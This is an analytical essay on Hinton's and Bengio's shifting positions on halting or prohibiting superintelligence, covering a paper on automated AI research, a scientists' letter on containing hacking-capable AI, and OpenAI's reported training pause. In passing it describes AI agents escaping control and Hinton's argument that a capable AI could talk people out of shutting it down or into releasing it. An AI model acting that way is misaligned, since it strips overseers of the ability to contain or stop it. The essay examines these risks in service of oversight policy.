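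Bengio was no calmer by late November, when he spoke to CBS News. Its November 24 article, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, describes him as worried that society isn't ready for what is coming.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Between Bengio's UN speech and his letter, he and Hinton published a paper with 20 other authors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

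The feared mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which can then do more and better research. A company could run many copies of these systems at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands.

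Progress also becomes harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects using a number, *r*, which they call the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the other effect and progress fades. If it is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate. Above 1, progress accelerates. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If a parliament then spent two years on a law, AI would advance in that time by about as much as it would in twenty years at the present rate.

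Chan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software advances alone could not cause an explosion. One training run can take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' skill. AI systems in 2026 also failed at some research tasks. GPT-6 could not solve some debugging problems that experienced people at OpenAI had solved. But Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years is a possibility to take seriously.

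Hinton and Bengio had already endorsed a limit on this kind of work in 2024, when they signed a set of red lines at the Beijing dialogue. One was that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It is debatable whether high-level supervision counts as enough approval, and whether Anthropic was already close to the line depends on the answer.

Chan and colleagues make milder demands. They want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, gives specific proposals. To get information, governments could place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI does and how fast the company's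 AI is improving. Otherwise, companies could automate most of their research before outsiders noticed, because they use their newest systems internally first.

To constrain an explosion, governments could set safety requirements for continuing development, put a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and make companies do AI research on networks not connected to the internet. They would monitor the riskiest experiments and build "the option to shut them down if needed". They would also negotiate agreements that let countries slow down together without fear of falling behind, and develop the verification tools for these agreements in advance. Preparing society includes emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass unemployment and a loss of control over AI.

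Neither the paper's abstract nor GovAI's list of proposals includes a prohibition on superintelligence. A speed limit would still let companies build it, only more slowly. Shutting down experiments "if needed" is a conditional halt, like the one Hinton and Bengio had supported in *Science* in 2024. The two men may have wanted more. Their co-authors included senior scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom would probably not have put their names to a call to prohibit what their companies were trying to build. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Hinton and Bengio were willing to accept as a start, but not that they had given up on a prohibition.

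The proposal for auditors inside companies is relevant to Hinton's worry that countries would not open their servers to foreign inspectors. Domestic auditors are easier to accept, and Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators by November 2026. Such auditors could tell the American government what American companies were doing, but China would still have to decide whether to believe the American government's account.

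### The October letter from 400 scientists

Hinton and Bengio also signed an open letter with about 400 scientists from 34 countries, which the press reported on 13 October. This letter is narrower and concerns the testing of AI that is good at breaking into computers. The scientists want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). That article and Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) both report that the scientists want the registry to be public eventually.

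The signatories think the companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. They want developers to isolate these models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. They also want everyone who tests such models to adopt containment standards immediately, while governments work out formal rules.

The demands in The News International's report do not include a pause or a prohibition. A company could meet all of them and still train a superintelligence, as long as it used a sealed network and reported any escape. That would not be safe by Hinton's argument, because an AI clever enough to talk people out of switching it off might also talk them into letting it out. The letter deals with existing systems, for which better containment could do a lot of good.

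Yann LeCun did not sign the letter and argued that the recent incidents came from engineering failures, not existential risk. Containment standards, the letter's main remedy, are meant to prevent such failures, so his argument does not count against them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thought the AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue AI. The Act might help in Europe, but the signatories wanted an international body.

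### OpenAI's reported pause

Stan's article on the intelligence-explosion paper also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. Stan doesn't give the pause's length, the conditions for ending it or the models' names, and OpenAI has not confirmed it in those terms, so the pause is better treated as a credible report than as an established fact. OpenAI also appears to have given up on at least one model. On 29 September, Transformer, which had published Bengio's letter, ran an article by Jasper Jackson under a headline describing the scrapping of Astra 6.1 as "a good call" that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make.

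If the report is accurate, a leading company stopped some of its training while its rivals were free to continue. Hinton had told interviewers in 2023 that competition would prevent this, so the pause is a counterexample to the strongest form of his argument. It is a weaker counterexample to the argument as a whole, because a company that has just lost control of its own agents has its own reasons to stop. It has to find the cause, and another incident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. When FLI asked companies to stop in 2023, nothing had gone wrong yet, so none of them had such a reason.

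OpenAI began the pause alone and could also end it alone. Nobody outside the company set the terms, so a rival deciding whether to slow down too could not have relied on the pause to last. A related complaint, in Jackson's headline, is that such decisions should not belong to the company. OpenAI was also under the kind of competitive pressure that had ended Google's restraint with its early chatbots. The pause shows that a large company can stop for a while, both technically and commercially, but not that it could keep a pause going while competitors caught up or moved ahead.

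### Krueger's case for stopping now

David Krueger, who like Bengio works at the University of Montreal and at Mila, told Vennavally-Rao that calls to slow down were "very, very welcome", but that the plans were not going "far enough, fast enough". He wanted an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

A slowdown might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies would build it in four years at their present speed. At half speed they would take eight years, which is enough time if the research takes eight years but not if it takes twelve. A prohibition with the conditions of the 2025 statement would last as long as the research took.

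The example also assumes that safety research continues at full speed while everything else slows. If safety research also runs at half speed, an eight-year task takes sixteen years and the slowdown gains nothing. This could happen if researchers need ever more capable models to learn from, as Hinton suggested in 2023. If Amodei is right that current models are a gold mine, however, researchers could make progress for some time without new ones. His claim also supports Krueger, since researchers would have plenty to study during a halt.

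Krueger was asking for more than Hinton and Bengio had in October 2025. Their statement concerned only superintelligence, whereas he wanted companies to "stop building more powerful AI now". His demand resembles the pause letter without its six-month period. Nobody would have to guess which model will be the last safe one, but people would give up the benefits of every improvement in general-purpose AI, including harmless ones, for an unknown number of years. The proposal would also need the agreement of the United States, which nine days later rejected international controls on AI at the Security Council.

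## Which explanations of the change fit the record

Hinton turned down one request for a halt in 2023 and signed another in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote both, but the requests differ on almost every point.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
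| For how long | At least six months | No end date |
| Who must act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Nobody named, though a prohibition implies governments |
| Enforcement | A "public and verifiable" pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback | None given |
| What ends it | Nothing beyond the passing of the agreed period | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

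Anyone who objected to the pause letter only because it was unenforceable had even more reason to object to the superintelligence statement. In 2023 FLI specified who had to stop and asked for a pause that others could verify. In 2025 it did neither, and asked for a halt that might have to last for decades. Either Hinton had become more hopeful about enforcement, or he had come to care less about it. FLI's press release contains no explanation from him, so the best evidence is what he said on related questions before and after he signed. Five explanations are worth testing, and more than one may be true.

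### A request that left useful AI alone

Hinton may have signed because FLI was asking for something different, in which case his opinions need not have changed. Under this explanation, he opposed a general halt both before and after October 2025, and was willing to limit the most dangerous systems well before then.

In his May 2023 tweet, Hinton said he wanted people to continue developing AI. In March 2024 he signed the Beijing red lines, which come close to prohibiting superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. He still opposed a general halt a year after signing the superintelligence statement. On 6 October 2026 he told the podcast host Nayeema Raza that AI would not stop and that its risks were no reason to refuse to use it, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. He wanted something like the American system for approving medicines,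 in which a developer must prove to independent assessors that a product is safe before releasing it. He had heard the idea at a private briefing for US senators.

The pause letter also left existing AI alone, which counts against this explanation. The Future of Life Institute even ended the letter by looking forward to a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of the AI they already had.

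But Hinton described the letter as a petition to stop working on AI, and his decision depended on what he thought FLI wanted, even if he was wrong. The pause would also have delayed the next general-purpose models, which he expected to benefit medicine and science. The 2025 statement concerns only a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. FLI also made this distinction much clearer in 2025. Hardin wrote in the press release that the signatories wanted controllable AI tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". Hinton had been telling interviewers for two years that AI development could not stop, and he could agree to the statement without contradicting that.

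The 2025 superintelligence statement also set a different condition for ending the halt. The pause letter asked for a delay of a set length, regardless of what researchers achieved during it, while the statement called for a halt until scientists agree that the result will be safe. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* quotes Hinton on the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. He said that slowing AI down was "not feasible" and was also "not the main point", which was to work out how to make AI benevolent. He did not think the problem should be described as a choice between fast and slow. The statement's condition is much closer to what he called the main point, even though its demand for control fits badly with his hope for a motherly AI.

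### Whether he had come to think a halt feasible

If Hinton had decided by October 2025 that countries could agree on a halt and check on one another, he would probably have told an interviewer so that year. Instead, he told One Decision in July 2025 that he saw no chance of stopping AI development. He had already called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in May 2023. After the OpenAI crisis, he told IT World Canada that there was too much money in going fast. OpenAI's arrangements had been "slanted entirely in favor of safety", he said, "and profits still won".

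The Future of Life Institute's website dates the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its launch. If the institute started collecting signatures then, Hinton could have signed within two months of the interview's release. That would have been a quick change of mind on a question he had answered the same way for more than two years.

He would also have had to change it back. In the interview Zhao published in December 2025, Hinton said that neither companies nor countries would collaborate on making AI smarter, because "they all want to have the smartest AI". He expected them to cooperate only on making AI that does not want to take over. Each country could have a research institute that tested methods on its own best AI, and the institutes could share successful methods without revealing how the AI worked. This plan assumes that countries go on building smarter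 AI. Hinton did not expect even this much cooperation from the United States while Donald Trump was president, and a prohibition without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies.

The evidence has a gap because interviewers mostly asked Hinton about stopping AI in general, and someone can believe that nobody can stop AI as a whole but that countries could ban superintelligence. Two of his objections, that AI is too useful to give up and that people can do research in secret, are weaker against the narrower ban. He had also signed the Venice statement of 2024, which called for research into verification. So he may have thought a ban on superintelligence somewhat more feasible than a general pause. But his objection that countries will not open their servers to inspectors applies to both, and he had repeated it in July.

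### Whether the danger seemed nearer

Hinton did think that superintelligence was coming sooner than he had expected. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reported in April that he had told CBS that AI was developing even faster than he had expected, citing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. When One Decision asked him in July which decision he most regretted, he said he should have seen the dangers much earlier. He had assumed there would be plenty of time to think about them once the technology worked, but it then improved at a rate "way beyond what anybody expected". Both remarks predate the launch of the statement, which makes them better evidence than later ones, since people sometimes adjust their forecasts to suit a position they have already taken.

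However, Hinton was already alarmed in 2023. That May, he told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Daniel quotes him from the same month as saying that the risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now". He still rejected a pause at the time, so believing the danger was near was not enough to make him sign then.

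The news in the months before the 2025 statement was also mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Hinton told Zhao that he was disappointed in it because he had expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. When he asked the new model whether Geoffrey Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, it answered no and added that he was confusing the prize with the Turing Award. He still thought that the money and talent going into AI would bring superintelligence "even sooner than I expected". But unlike Bengio in March 2023, he was not reacting to a sudden breakthrough.

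Hinton compared forecasting AI to driving at night in fog. A driver can see tail lights 100 yards ahead quite clearly but can't see those at 200 yards at all, because each yard of fog removes the same fraction of the light. He thought people could foresee the next year or two of AI, but that ten years was much too far. This is a good reason to want a rule in place before anyone can see superintelligence coming, whatever date anyone predicts for it.

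A nearer danger makes a halt more desirable but no easier to enforce, and may make it harder, because governments have less time to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors. The nearer danger can therefore explain why Hinton wanted to sign something in 2025, but not why he overlooked the objection that had kept him from signing in 2023. He made his most urgent remarks in October 2026, a year after he signed, when he spoke of "alien beings" and said that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

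### Leaving Google

Hinton worked for Google when FLI published the pause letter, but he retired about five weeks later. His job can therefore explain only about the first five weeks of the 31 months between the letter and FLI's superintelligence statement. If it had been the only obstacle, one would expect him to have signed the pause letter once he left, but he criticised the letter instead, although he did sign the extinction statement.

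Hinton has since told One Decision that the newspapers' story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth was "a myth". He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, since he kept forgetting things. His boss had invited him to stay, do safety research and say what he liked, but Hinton expected that he would still censor himself if he stayed. He said he now felt "responsible to nobody", but that was already true in June 2023.

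### Signing to put pressure on politicians

By 2025 Hinton was arguing that politicians would not stand up to the technology companies unless the public pushed them. He told One Decision that politicians "will just blow with the wind", and he made the same argument to Zhao. A short statement signed by famous people is an obvious way to reach the public, and the Future of Life Institute meant this one to show how many people opposed a rush to superintelligence.

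Someone can sign for this purpose without believing that governments will comply. That would explain how Hinton could say in July that nobody would stop AI and soon afterwards call for a prohibition.

But Hinton already thought in 2023 that the pause letter might be good publicity, and that was not enough to make him sign a request he considered silly. The superintelligence statement called for something he had nearly endorsed in Beijing, and it would not take away the AI people already used.

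A combination of explanations therefore best fits the dated evidence. FLI had narrowed its request to one that Hinton thought sensible, and he had come to believe that only public pressure would move politicians. The nearer danger gave him another reason to sign. But this account is pieced together from remarks about other things, and he might give a different one if asked.

### How much a signature can show

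A signature is good evidence of a belief only if the person would probably not have signed without holding that belief. Bayes' rule makes this exact. After someone signs, the odds that they hold the belief are the earlier odds multiplied by the probability that they would sign if they held it, divided by the probability that they would sign if they did not. All the probabilities below are invented.

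The first belief to consider is that a halt on superintelligence would be desirable. Suppose Hinton would sign the October 2025 statement with a probability of 0.8 if he believed this and 0.1 if he did not, and that an observer had previously thought the two equally likely. His signature would then be 8 times as likely if he held the belief, so it would raise the observer's odds from even to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%.

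After the July interview, an observer might give only a 20% chance that Hinton believes a halt is feasible. Suppose again that he would sign with a probability of 0.8 if he believed it. He might easily sign even if he didn't, since a person can want a ban without expecting one, so suppose the probability is 0.6 in that case. In 100 hypothetical cases, Hinton believes a halt is feasible in 20 and signs in 16 of those. He doesn't believe it in the other 80 and signs in 48 of those. He therefore believes a halt is feasible in 16 of the 64 cases where he signs, or 25%, so the signature raises the probability by only five percentage points.

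The 0.6 is the easiest of these numbers to dispute. Hinton had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought a pause was not feasible, so perhaps he rarely signs requests he considers unrealistic. If the figure is 0.2, only 16 of the 80 doubters sign, the same number as among the believers, and the probability that he thought a ban on superintelligence feasible rises to 50%. But we would then have to count his later remarks too. Suppose that if he thought a ban feasible, there was a 30% chance he would tell Raza that AI will not stop, and if he did not, a 90% chance. That remark lowers the probability from 50% back to 25%.

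Other evidence besides the signature also suggests that Hinton thought a halt desirable. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. Someone who reasons this way will want to prevent superintelligence even if the risk is fairly low, and whether or not he expects governments to agree. The comparison makes caution look easier than it may be, because a traveller can usually take the next bus, while giving up superintelligence might mean giving up cures that nobody could find another way. But Hinton also thinks that if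 AI takes over, people will not get "a second chance".

### What changed for Bengio

Bengio signed both the call for a pause and the call to prohibit superintelligence, so there is no refusal to explain. He worked at a university throughout and thought from the start that signatures were a good way to alert the public. His main worry changed, and so did the length of the halt he would support.

When Bengio signed the pause letter, he worried mainly about misuse, called himself "fundamentally optimistic" about technology and wanted only a slowdown. By October 2025 his main worry was misalignment, and he signed a call for a halt with no end date.

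The new worry, that researchers don't know how to make AI pursue the right goals, may explain the longer halt. If that is the main danger, the halt has to last until they find out how, and nobody can predict when they will. A fixed period then makes little sense, except as a start. It makes more sense if the main danger is misuse, because a pause gives lawmakers time to write rules, and they can at least estimate how long they need.

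Most of this change in Bengio's position took place in 2023. By late July he was suggesting to the Senate a ban on some advanced AI until there was clear evidence of safety. He now expected human-level AI much sooner, and his rule for weighing risks gave more weight to nearer catastrophes. The one-sentence statement of October 2025 was close to what he had proposed two years earlier, but it added public support as a condition.

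Greater optimism about international agreements does not seem to have contributed to the change. In 2023 Bengio cited the control of nuclear weapons as a reason to think that "we can reach a similar agreement for AI". By October 2026 he was instead citing the failed 1946 plan to control the atomic bomb. He supported a much longer halt than in 2023 while sounding less confident that governments would agree to one. Hinton also endorsed a prohibition without seeming to expect it.

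### Why two signatures are not two independent votes

Hinton and Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, both signed the statement. How strongly their signatures suggest that a prohibition is wise depends on whether they reached their opinions separately.

Suppose an expert would sign with a probability of 0.6 if a prohibition were justified and 0.2 if it were not, a ratio of 3. These numbers are also invented. A reader who starts at even odds should be 75% confident that a prohibition is justified after one signature. If the second expert reached an opinion independently, the ratios multiply to 9, and the reader should go to 90%. But if the second expert signs whatever the first one signs, the second signature adds no evidence, and the reader should stay at 75%. The truth is probably in between. Suppose that once Bengio has signed, Hinton would sign with a probability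 of 0.9 if the prohibition were justified and 0.6 if it were not. Hinton's signature then adds a ratio of only 1.5, and the reader should go to about 82%.

Hinton and Bengio would have good reasons to agree even if they were wrong. They spent decades on the same kind of research, watched the same systems improve, and use the same arguments. For example, Bengio repeated Hinton's point to the Senate that identical copies of a model can share what they learn. If that argument contains a mistake, both men have probably made it.

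The signatures also share an organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wrote both texts and says it consulted Bengio on the first. FLI could choose whom to invite, and a list of signatories doesn't show which experts read the text and declined. The 2023 and 2025 lists overlap, with Russell, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu prominent on both. The wording also matters, because a text vague enough for one cautious scientist to sign will probably suit a colleague with similar fears.

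Hinton and Bengio also often sign the same documents. On 13 October 2026, the day The Guardian published Hinton's remark about alien beings, they joined about 400 scientists in signing the letter on testing AI that can hack, as Constantin reports. Since May 2023 they had put their names to at least nine of the same statements, letters and papers. It would be a serious mistake to count these as eighteen separate expert opinions.

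Hinton and Bengio do not simply copy each other, however. They disagreed about the pause letter, which Bengio signed and Hinton did not, although he was free to from May. Yann LeCun shared the prize and much of the same training but rejects their view of the danger, so a background in neural networks does not by itself lead to that view. Signatories who had something to lose by signing offer a better second opinion on the prohibition. They include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who called for a ban on what their own employers were trying to build, though they too were responding to FLI's wording.
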